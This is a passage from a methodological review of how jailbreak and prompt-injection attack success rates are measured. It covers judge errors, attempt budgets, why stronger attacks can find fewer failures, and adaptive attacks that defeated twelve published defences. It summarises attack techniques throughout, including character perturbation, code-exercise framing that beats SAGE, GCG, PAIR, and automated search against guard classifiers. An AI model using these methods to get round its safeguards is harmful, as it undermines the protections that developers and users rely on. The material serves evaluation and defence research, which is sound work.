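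In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. Human reviewers checked 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged and rated 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps this percentage with the one for the remaining responses.) In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

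Four other judges did little better than chance on these responses, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. This result overstates how unreliable judges are in general, because the sample contains only responses that one judge had already flagged, which excludes most of the easy refusals. The sample is a fairer test of judging after repeated attempts, since a long search also ends with a collection of flagged responses. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

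### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how much a success rate can depend on the judge. They tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results in three ways:

- keyword matching, which counts a response as a success for the attacker if it contains no phrase from a list of common refusals
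- a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers
- a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which follows published instructions to check whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is

Each percentage below is a share of 150 cases, 50 requests on each of three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
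| PAIR (another model revises the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, ranked first under two of the procedures and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

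The model judge counted 56 successes for DeepInception where the classifier found none, so it is not simply the strictest scorer. No one checked its accuracy against human labels in this setting. The judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so its verdicts may be biased towards those two attacks.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for GCG. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the success rate was 93.3% when scored by keyword matching and 62.6% when judged by GPT-4o. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-4o put the rate at 4.0%, and keyword matching was useless because the model rarely wrote the standard refusal phrases in its reasoning.

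They also tried a version of GCG that searches more alternatives. On the Llama model, it raised the keyword rate to 73.6% but left GPT-4o's rate about the same. The keyword gain is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. It still illustrates how a new attack could look stronger under a loose judge without getting more harmful answers.

### How much of one increase was real

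Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives a rough estimate of how much of an increase comes from scoring. They sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B with no attack. With one response per request, the success rate was zero under all three scoring procedures. When they sampled 100 responses per request at a common default temperature, the rate rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. The rate was about 42% when checked manually.

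If the manual check is right, more than half of the increase under keyword matching was false, compared with about a sixth under the model judge. A false-alarm rate of about 0.15% per response would be enough to explain the model judge's extra eight points. The researchers describe the check as informal and subjective, so these shares are approximate. The check still suggests that about 20 of the 50 requests got a harmful answer within 100 attempts, although none did on the first.

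Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Unchanged requests succeeded 83% of the time with 50 responses each at a very high temperature. The earlier comparison had reported 31% for unchanged requests with one response each, and 88% for the best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 83% may be false alarms, since high temperatures can make responses incoherent. But much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from having about 50 times as many attempts.

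Some of the requests in that comparison were also not harmful. The list was meant to contain requests that AI companies' rules forbid, but the researchers found that only one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if fulfilled. A model that helpfully answered the other nine would be scored as unsafe even by a perfect judge.

### When two success rates are comparable

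Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. A medical trial fails this condition, in their example, if it compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt is the same kind of error.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many searches or responses each was allowed, using the model judge throughout. In their original test, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single response. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The cut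 also removed four of rewriting's five starting points, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

Second, the measurements must be valid, which requires more than using the same judge for both sides of the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge could report a 46% failure rate for one and 60% for the other if it misses more failures on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. The same could happen with two budgets if the larger one produces kinds of responses that the judge tends to misclassify.

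### Judges that miss real failures

Judges can also make the count too low. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, although about one in six of its flags was wrong. The other three, small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65%.

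Gao then added harmless text around responses that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful content intact. This reversed 57% to 100% of the prompted models' verdicts, but only 3% of the classifier's. However, an optimisation attack that used the classifier's internal parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

Some jailbreaks disguise harmful content in a similar way without targeting the judge. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 responses, and the resulting attack success rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Small judges tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when they were framed as fiction or history. On a second set of responses, one of these judges found no successful attacks, whereas human labels for a sample implied a success rate of about 28%. The judge still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the responses because most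 were refusals that both recognised.

Extra attempts can make up for failures that a judge misses at random, but they also add false alarms until every task looks broken. If the judge catches a random quarter of successful attacks, the attacker needs roughly four times as many attempts to reach the same count, but the count still rises towards the same level. If the judge always misses a certain kind of answer, more attempts with an attack that produces only that kind will not raise the count. A tester who switches to such an attack could see the count fall even though the target is failing more often.

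### Correcting the count

The most direct remedy is to check each reported success again. If a second judge has the same 1% false-alarm rate and makes its mistakes independently, both will wrongly flag the same response once in 10,000 times. After 100 attempts, the share of tasks with a false failure falls from 63% to 1%. The benefit is smaller if the judges make the same mistakes, as they often did in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, so a human reviewer is a better second check than a similar model. If the reviewer rejects a success, the attack should resume on that task.

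Asking the same judge again is less useful. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge called the response harmful ten times out of ten. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The researchers conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates by that amount, but they had no human labels to confirm it. Their rule also discards real successes, because a judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. When they turned off the judge's randomness, ten verdicts gave the same result as one, so any consistent mistakes remained.

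If checking every success would cost too much, testers can label a sample and correct the reported rate statistically. Let θ be the true share of responses that are harmful, t the share of those that the judge catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The judge will then flag a share r of all responses, where

r = tθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical testing. For example, if a judge flags 14% of responses, catches 90% of the harmful ones (t) and has a false-alarm rate of 5% (f), the corrected rate is 10.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because t − f is close to zero. If t is 55% and f is 45%, a one-point error in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

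The formula corrects the rate for single responses. ASR@N also depends on how many attempts each task receives and how the tester combines the verdicts, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure. One way to do this is to have people read the flagged responses for a sample of the tasks reported as broken.

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the share of flags that are correct. This doesn't correct for missed failures, and the share must be remeasured for each attack and budget because it falls as real successes become rarer. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest collecting several flagged responses per task. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being correct, five flags would include at least one real success 71% of the time. But on a task where the target never fails, all five flags would be wrong, so people still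 need to read the responses.

### What a report must state

Nguyen and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues and Bin Safi all propose lists of details that researchers should publish. To compare the failures found with two budgets, a reader needs at least the following for each:

- the unit, meaning whether the percentage counts single responses or tasks broken at least once, and how many there were
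- the number of attempts allowed per task, how they were divided between separate searches, and how many responses the judge saw
- the stopping rule, including whether the attack stopped at the first flag and whether it resumed after a reviewer rejected one
- the judge's exact version, instructions, threshold and temperature, and whether the attack used the same judge to guide its search
- the judge's false-alarm and miss rates against human labels, measured on responses from the same attack and target at each budget

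Bin Safi also proposes publishing how often the judge used each label, which takes no extra work. This would expose a judge that never chose "comply" in 900 responses, even if its overall agreement with another judge looked good. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a baseline in which the tester sends the unchanged requests as many times as the attack is allowed to try. The difference between that baseline and the attack's result shows how much the attack adds beyond the extra attempts.

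## Why do some stronger attacks find fewer failures than weaker ones?

A stronger attack can break fewer tasks than a weaker one, although repeating the same attack cannot lower the total number of tasks it has broken. The stronger attack may run for longer, use more information about the target, choose from more techniques or combine several at once. When it breaks fewer tasks, testers often assume it has a fault. This assumption comes from research on image classifiers, where a short proof supports it.

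### Where the assumption comes from

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers usually limit the change to any one pixel to some amount ε, which they call the attacker's budget. In this field, a larger budget therefore means more distortion, regardless of the number of attempts.

Let B(ε) be the set of all altered images within the limit, and let the loss be a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Every image in B(0.01) is also in B(0.03), so

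largest loss in B(0.03) ≥ largest loss in B(0.01)

An attacker who always found the worst allowed image could never do worse with a larger ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that with enough distortion the attacker must win. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

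Real attackers cannot check every image, so most follow the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. They move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, recalculate the gradient and repeat. Gradient masking occurs when a defence blocks this method by making the gradient useless. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that the gradient may, for example, be close to zero, be too noisy or point in the wrong direction.

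Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which changes to make. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and a cruder attack that changes pixels at random might find one that the more sophisticated, gradient-based attack misses.

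In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) concluded that seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking. They got past six of the seven completely and one partly. Against defences like the rounding example, they ran each image through the real defence but calculated the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. This gradient was slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough, over many steps, to find adversarial images. Four of the seven defences, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

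They also listed five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than an attack that takes many.
- An attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs does better than one who can inspect its internal workings.
- Random changes, tried 100,000 times or more, find adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.
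- Unlimited distortion does not bring the success rate to 100%.

In the first four cases, the stronger attacker has every option the weaker one has, so the problem must be how the stronger attacker searches. Carlini and colleagues recommended further checks in 2019. Testers should double the number of steps and confirm that this doesn't raise the success rate. If the defence makes random choices, they should fix those choices and confirm that the attack then works. They should also try any new attack on a model they know to be weak.

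These checks became routine. For example, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that a new defence's accuracy fell steadily to zero as ε grew, and cites this as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. But Carlini and colleagues warned that their list of checks was neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound test, and that some ineffective defences would probably pass all of them.

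The idea that stronger attacks find more failures was therefore a standard for judging attacks, which researchers wrote down because so many published tests had failed to meet it. It applies less well to language models. The proof that a stronger attack finds at least as many failures requires one attacker's options to include the other's, which is rarely true of jailbreak methods. A method that adds random typing errors to a request will never rewrite the request as a computer program, however long it runs. No amount of change to a prompt guarantees success either, since a model can refuse a prompt of any length. When a stronger jailbreak method finds fewer failures than a weaker one, the result may therefore reflect real properties of the methods and the target rather than a fault in either attack.

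### Reversals that a larger budget would remove

An unchanging attack with any chance of breaking a task will almost certainly break it eventually, so as the number of attempts grows, ASR@N approaches the share of tasks on which the attack's chance of success is above zero. Two attacks that can break the same tasks will therefore approach the same ASR@N, even if one is far behind for the first thousand attempts. Their ranking can also change before then, as Feng and colleagues found.

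A wide search can temporarily fall behind a narrow one in this way. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which an attacker tried to divert an agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with prompt injections. A general attacker that adapted to the target and had 150 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 40% of scenarios. An attacker limited to one technique, which disguises the planted text as a separate turn in the conversation, succeeded in 64%.

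The general attacker probably found fewer failures because it made most of its attempts with less effective techniques. Suppose only one of ten techniques works on a given task, and it succeeds on 1% of attempts. An attacker who uses that technique for all 150 attempts has a 78% chance of success. An attacker who divides the attempts equally among the ten techniques uses the working one only 15 times and has a 14% chance. The second attacker would need 1,500 attempts to match the first attacker's chance.

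The comparison makes the narrow search look better than it is if the testers chose the technique because they already knew it worked well. A tester without that knowledge might have to try each of the ten techniques 150 times, which also takes 1,500 attempts. The Gemini result is good evidence that 150 general attempts had not exhausted one technique, but it doesn't show that a tester facing an unfamiliar model should rely on a single technique.

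A larger budget removes this kind of reversal only if the attacker keeps returning to every technique. Many feedback-driven attackers drop techniques that seem to be failing. In the example, there is an 86% chance that 15 attempts with the one working technique all fail. An attacker that permanently drops a technique after 15 failures would therefore usually lose the only way to break the task, and further attempts would not help.

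Feedback doesn't guarantee a more successful attack. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defences for Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases, but not in the other eight.

Long conversations may also bring attackers little advantage. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages, often changing course when the target refuses. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested automated multi-turn attacks on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025). After accounting for what attackers learn from refusals, they found that these attacks did about as well as repeated single-message attacks.

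Whether a conversation is worth the effort depends on what else the attacker could do with the same number of messages. If a single message succeeds 2% of the time, ten separate messages have an 18% chance of at least one success. A ten-message conversation therefore has to succeed more than 18% of the time to do better. If it succeeded exactly 18% of the time, a tester who compared it with one message would see a ninefold advantage, even though ten separate messages would be just as likely to succeed. Conversations also take more computation per message, because the model has to process everything said so far.

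In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that single-message and multi-turn tests ranked leading closed models differently, so a buyer should not rely on single-message results alone. The rankings may differ because conversation itself exposes new weaknesses, but giving the attacker more attempts at each model can also change a ranking. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to add a third condition in which the attacker sends as many unconnected messages as there are turns in the conversation.

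### Varying the wrong part of an attack

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, studied a much larger gap between two attacks with the same budget of 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests. One was Best-of-N, which randomly changes characters in the request. The other presented the request as a code-completion exercise and sent the same text every time, relying on the randomness of the target's replies.

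The defence was SAGE, which adds an instruction telling the target to assess the request before answering it. SAGE's developers had reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average. On Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, character changes succeeded on 3% of the tasks in 100 attempts and the code exercise succeeded on 67%. The figures were 0% and 22% on Qwen2.5-7B, and 0% and 15% on Gemma-2-9B. With no defence, the two attacks had similar success rates on Llama, at 89% and 95%, so comparing them there would have given a tester little warning of the difference.

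Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the repeated code exercise broke 9 to 68 times as many tasks as the sum of its two ingredients. This comparison makes the result look more surprising than it is. One ingredient is the code exercise sent once, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on Llama, and the other is 100 attempts with character changes. We would expect repetition alone to raise the 4.7% greatly. If every task had a 4.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, 100 attempts would break 99% of them. The comparison of 3% with 67% is more informative because both attacks had the same number of attempts.

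The attacks in that comparison still differ in two ways. The code exercise changes the form of the request, while the character method changes the text from one attempt to the next. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues ran further combinations on Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested a different kind of defence, Meta's LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that blocks requests that seem harmful. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each attack succeeded on at least once.

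| What the attacker sends 100 times | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| A new paraphrase each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| The code exercise, unchanged | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| A code exercise made from a new paraphrase each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Turning the request into a code exercise defeated SAGE. Without paraphrasing, this change raised the count from 7 to 67. Using a new paraphrase in the code exercise each time raised the count only to 74, and that increase may be chance. For LlamaGuard-3, paraphrasing had the larger effect. It raised the count for the code exercise from 13 to 57, while turning paraphrased requests into code exercises raised the count only from 52 to 57, which may also be chance.

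The table also contains other reversals. With no defence, character changes broke 20 more tasks than paraphrases did, but against LlamaGuard-3 they broke 36 fewer. Against SAGE, they broke four fewer tasks than resending the plain request did, though that difference is too small to prove much. An attack's record against an undefended model is therefore a poor guide to how it will do once the developer adds a defence.

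The explanation depends on which part of the system could make a new mistake on each attempt. A classifier gives the same verdict on the same text, so it will block every copy of a request it has blocked once, but it could misjudge any of 100 new wordings. With SAGE, the target assesses the request and answers it in a single response. Randomness in that response also affects the assessment, so the target may misjudge a request when it is repeated word for word.

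Zhang and colleagues checked this by setting the target's temperature to zero to remove the randomness, then sending the code exercise 100 times as before. On Llama-3.1-8B, the number of tasks broken fell from 59 to 16 with SAGE, compared with a fall from 96 to 83 with no defence. With a similar defence, which asks a separate model to assess the request at temperature zero, the number fell only from 21 to 13. The results on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B followed the same pattern. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the difference between the two defences was too uncertain to confirm the pattern.

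New wordings help only if they change something the classifier responds to. In another test, the paraphrases contained as many distinct texts as the character changes, but compared with the character changes, one classifier let the paraphrases through on 26 fewer tasks and another on 33 more. An attack that gets past the classifier must also get a harmful answer from the target. LlamaGuard-3 let at least one character-changed version through on 53 tasks and the code exercise through on only 14, but the attacks succeeded on 16 and 13 tasks respectively, because the target gave harmful answers to so few of the character-changed requests.

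More attempts would not remove all of these reversals. If a deterministic classifier blocks a text once, it will block that text every time. Character changes did poorly against SAGE, but a longer test might break some of the tasks that 100 attempts did not.

### How much of the 67% was harmful

Many of the failures that Zhang and colleagues counted were mild. They regraded every successful response on a three-point scale, where the top grade meant specific, usable help. When only top-grade responses counted, the number of the 100 tasks on which the code exercise succeeded fell from 67 to 24 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma-2-9B.

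The reversal on Llama holds under this stricter standard, because character changes broke only three tasks there even under the looser one. The remaining difference on Qwen is too uncertain to support a conclusion, and a single task on Gemma is consistent with no real effect. All the results also rely on one judge, although using a different judge changed the four SAGE results for the code exercise by no more than ten tasks. The targets were open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the percentages provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

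The study also nearly reported a meaningless result. The target originally ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The code exercise never changed either, so the 100 attempts at it were effectively one attempt repeated 100 times, apart from tiny numerical differences in processing. Each response was genuine, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. The researchers noticed it, raised the temperature for both attacks and reran the whole experiment.

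They suggest counting the distinct responses to each task and dividing by the number of attempts. A typical value near 1 means the attempts really differed, and in the corrected experiment it was between 0.97 and 1. A low value needs investigation but doesn't always mean an error, since a classifier that blocks every attempt will return the same standard refusal each time. Without this check, a tester could give an attack a hundred times the budget, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the target had withstood a long search.

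### Searching for a stand-in for harm

Some stronger attacks find fewer failures because they are better at optimising a measure that only approximates failure. Generating and judging a full response after every small change to a prompt would be slow, so optimisation attacks use a quicker measure. GCG, for example, adjusts a string of characters in the prompt to make the target more likely to begin its reply with words of agreement. A model that starts by agreeing often goes on to give a harmful answer, but it can also change course or give an answer that is vague or wrong.

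Suppose one string makes the target agree 90% of the time, but only a tenth of those replies are harmful. Another makes it agree 40% of the time, and half of those replies are harmful. The second string gets a harmful reply 20% of the time and the first only 9%, but an optimiser that measures agreement will rank the first string higher. If the optimiser finds the second string early and the first one later, running it for longer makes the attack worse.

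Even with an unlimited budget, a perfect search would still find the string that produces the most agreement, which may not be the one that produces the most harmful response. This mismatch may explain why many of the optimisation methods that Beyer and colleagues tested barely changed how harmful the responses were.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting both the loss and the success rate against the number of attack steps. For a jailbreak, the two curves can show why the attack is failing. If the loss stops improving, the search is stuck, as it is under gradient masking. If the loss keeps improving but judged harm does not increase, the loss is a poor proxy for harm. The remedy is to use a different measure or have the judge also test prompts from earlier in the search.

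### Jailbreaks that make the answer worse

An attack can also get the target to answer but make the answer worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. A heavily disguised request may be harder to recognise as harmful, but it is also harder to understand and answer well.

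This loss is hard to measure on harmful requests, because testers would need to know whether dangerous instructions were correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then used jailbreaks to get the models to answer anyway, and measured the "jailbreak tax", the drop in accuracy compared with the original models. In tests of eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions, accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

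The tax can reverse a ranking because a useful failure requires two things. The target has to answer, and the answer has to be good:

chance of a useful answer = chance that the target answers × chance that its answer is correct

If a light disguise gets an answer 30% of the time and 90% of those answers are correct, 27% of attempts give a useful answer. If a heavy disguise gets an answer 80% of the time but only 20% of those answers are correct, 16% of attempts do. The heavy disguise would score far higher under a judge that looks only for refusals, but lower under one that checks the content. Both judges can be accurate because they measure different things.

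More attempts only partly make up for the tax. With the heavy disguise, 20 attempts would almost certainly include at least one correct answer, so a tester with an answer key would count the task as broken. A real attacker has no key and may not be able to tell the three or so correct answers from the thirteen wrong ones. Without another way to check the answers, the extra attempts could confuse the attacker more than they help.

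### Combining attacks

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Jailbreaking* that combining two techniques that each sometimes get past a model usually doesn't work better than using one alone. They took twelve simple ways of rewriting a harmful request, such as translating it, paraphrasing it or placing it in a story. They then applied every possible pair in both orders, 132 combinations in all, to 520 AdvBench requests. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model, which are old and fairly weak. They were chosen because simple attacks still sometimes work on them.

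Bugnot and colleagues counted a combination of two techniques as successful if both changes were still recognisable in the final prompt and it succeeded more often than either technique alone. Depending on the model, only 5–14% of combinations met both criteria. No combination improved the success rate on all three models.

Many combinations failed because one change destroyed the other. For example, when the attacker scrambled the characters of a request first, the program that applied the next technique often produced a prompt that lacked one of the two changes. Other prompts kept both changes but still rarely worked. Combinations that paired an instruction to ignore earlier rules with scrambling, translation, encryption or paraphrasing succeeded only 0.76% of the time on average, while translation alone had worked on 24% of requests against GPT-3.5.

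Adding a weak technique to a strong one also tended to make the strong one less effective. The best single technique, setting the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 47–70% of requests, while the average technique succeeded on only 7–15%. Putting an already rewritten request in a story usually worked better than the other rewriting alone, but less well than the story alone.

The 5–14% figure is a rough estimate of how often combinations help. About half of the pairs dropped out before the final comparison because too few of their prompts kept both changes, so the share among workable pairs is probably higher. But any increase over the two separate techniques, however small, counted as an improvement. Some pairs had fewer than 200 usable prompts, and at that size a success rate near 10% can easily vary by two or three percentage points by chance.

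These results are consistent with the success of the repeated code exercise against SAGE. Zhang and colleagues combined a rewriting technique with repetition, and the repeated attack still includes everything a single attempt could have achieved. When an attacker instead applies two rewriting techniques to the same prompt, the target never receives the version with only one of them. If that version would have worked, the combination loses a success that more attempts with the combined prompt may never recover.

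### Keeping the weaker attack

Testers can prevent most of these losses by adding stronger attacks to the weaker ones instead of replacing them. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting each test item as a failure if any of the attacks succeeded on it. Adding an attack, like repeating an attempt, then can't lower the total number of failures found, though it may not raise it.

Reporting only the best attack loses this guarantee and hides failures. If one attack breaks tasks 1 to 6 out of ten and another breaks tasks 5 to 8, the best single attack breaks 60% of the tasks, while the two together break 80%. OpenAI's practice of re-running old jailbreaks before new rounds of testing is useful for the same reason, since new attackers may miss weaknesses that earlier attackers found.

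The guarantee requires more total attempts, because each earlier attack must keep all of its own. If a tester has a fixed total of 100 attempts per task, adding a second attack means taking some attempts from the first, and the tester could find fewer failures. Testers can save resources by running the less demanding attacks first and using the more demanding ones only on tasks that remain unbroken.

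That saving makes it harder to check whether the stronger attack works properly. Carlini and colleagues advise examining the cases in which a weaker attack succeeds and a stronger one fails, to see what they have in common. Those cases will not appear in the results if the tester never tries the stronger attack on tasks that the weaker one has already broken. Running every attack on a small random sample of the tasks would reveal such cases with modest extra effort.

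## What changes when the attacker adapts to the defence?

A budget curve shows how many tasks an attack has broken after each number of attempts. It describes only that attack, so it doesn't show how well a different attack would do if someone designed it after studying the defence. Developers run into this problem when they test a defence with a static attack, see few successes however often they repeat it, and conclude that the defence works.

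### Two curves for the same target

Suppose a developer tests a defended agent with a fixed set of known attacks. These attacks have a 20% chance of success per attempt on 10% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. An attacker who studies the defence then finds a technique that can work on 90% of the tasks, but with only a 2% chance of success per attempt.

| Attempts per task | Tasks broken by the static attack | Tasks broken by the new attack |
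|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% |
| 100 | 10% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% |

With one attempt per task, the two attacks look equally weak. By 100 attempts, the static attack has reached its limit and the new one has broken most of the tasks. The static attack's curve levels off at the share of tasks that attack can ever break, so the developer could correctly predict that a million more attempts with it would find nothing new. Neither the curve nor forecasts made with Feng and colleagues' method contain information about techniques the developer hasn't tried.

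### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers first learned this lesson from adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences and got past all of them. Nearly all the developers had already run tests they called adaptive, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

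One defence kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network and set the others to zero. A tiny change to the image could then make the output jump, so the gradient was of little use to an attacker. According to its developers, the best version still classified 50.0% of images correctly under attack. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but it seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at every step. This smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

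The new attack also needed two million gradient calculations per image (20,000 for each of 100 steps), compared with 40 for one run of the original. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation, although running the old attack ten times longer had not solved the problem.

A second defence shows more clearly what an attack's design contributes. The defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted in an unusual way. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks were detectable because they produced images that the classifier was either abnormally sure or abnormally unsure about. Tramèr and colleagues used a standard optimisation method with a new goal of matching the classifier's scores for an ordinary image of another class. Detection fell to 17% or less, and to zero after one more adjustment.

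"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences it examined, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The second conclusion now looks too strong, because a language model can read a description of a defence and write attacks to suit it.

### Twelve defences for language models

Tramèr and Carlini also took part in the corresponding study of language models, *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, which fall into four groups:

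- instructions added to the prompt: Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks
- training on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign
- separate classifiers that screen text: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor
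- hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about: Data Sentinel and MELON

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2% on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks with ready-made injections. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, choosing the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence. They used the gradient method GCG only against RPO. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model wrote an attack, received the target's output and a score, and then tried again. Each session had five rounds, and there were 32 sessions per task. Training then made the attacker more likely to produce attacks like those that had scored well. For each defence, the attacker also received the part of the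 paper that explains how the defence works.

The third family was an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. The program kept a pool of attack texts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new versions of the promising ones. A separate model graded every attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not have shown whether the search was getting closer to a successful attack. The fourth family consisted of attacks by more than 500 people, who competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

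Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of tasks against RPO and on all tasks against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. GCG reached 96% against RPO, and the search attack reached 96% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel failed in every case, and the attacker made the target model perform a different task about as accurately as an undefended model would. The next table shows results for the other seven defences on two underlying models, as shares of up to 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The static attack is a single fixed template.

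| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
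| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show how little a static test can reveal. The template never broke this model, even with no defence. A developer who added any of the seven defences would therefore have measured a success rate of zero whether or not the defence helped.

Some of the gap between the static and search columns may come from extra attempts, since the search could make up to 800 queries while the template was a single text. But the search usually succeeded early, with the median number of queries before the first success ranging from 13 to 110 across the pairings in the table.

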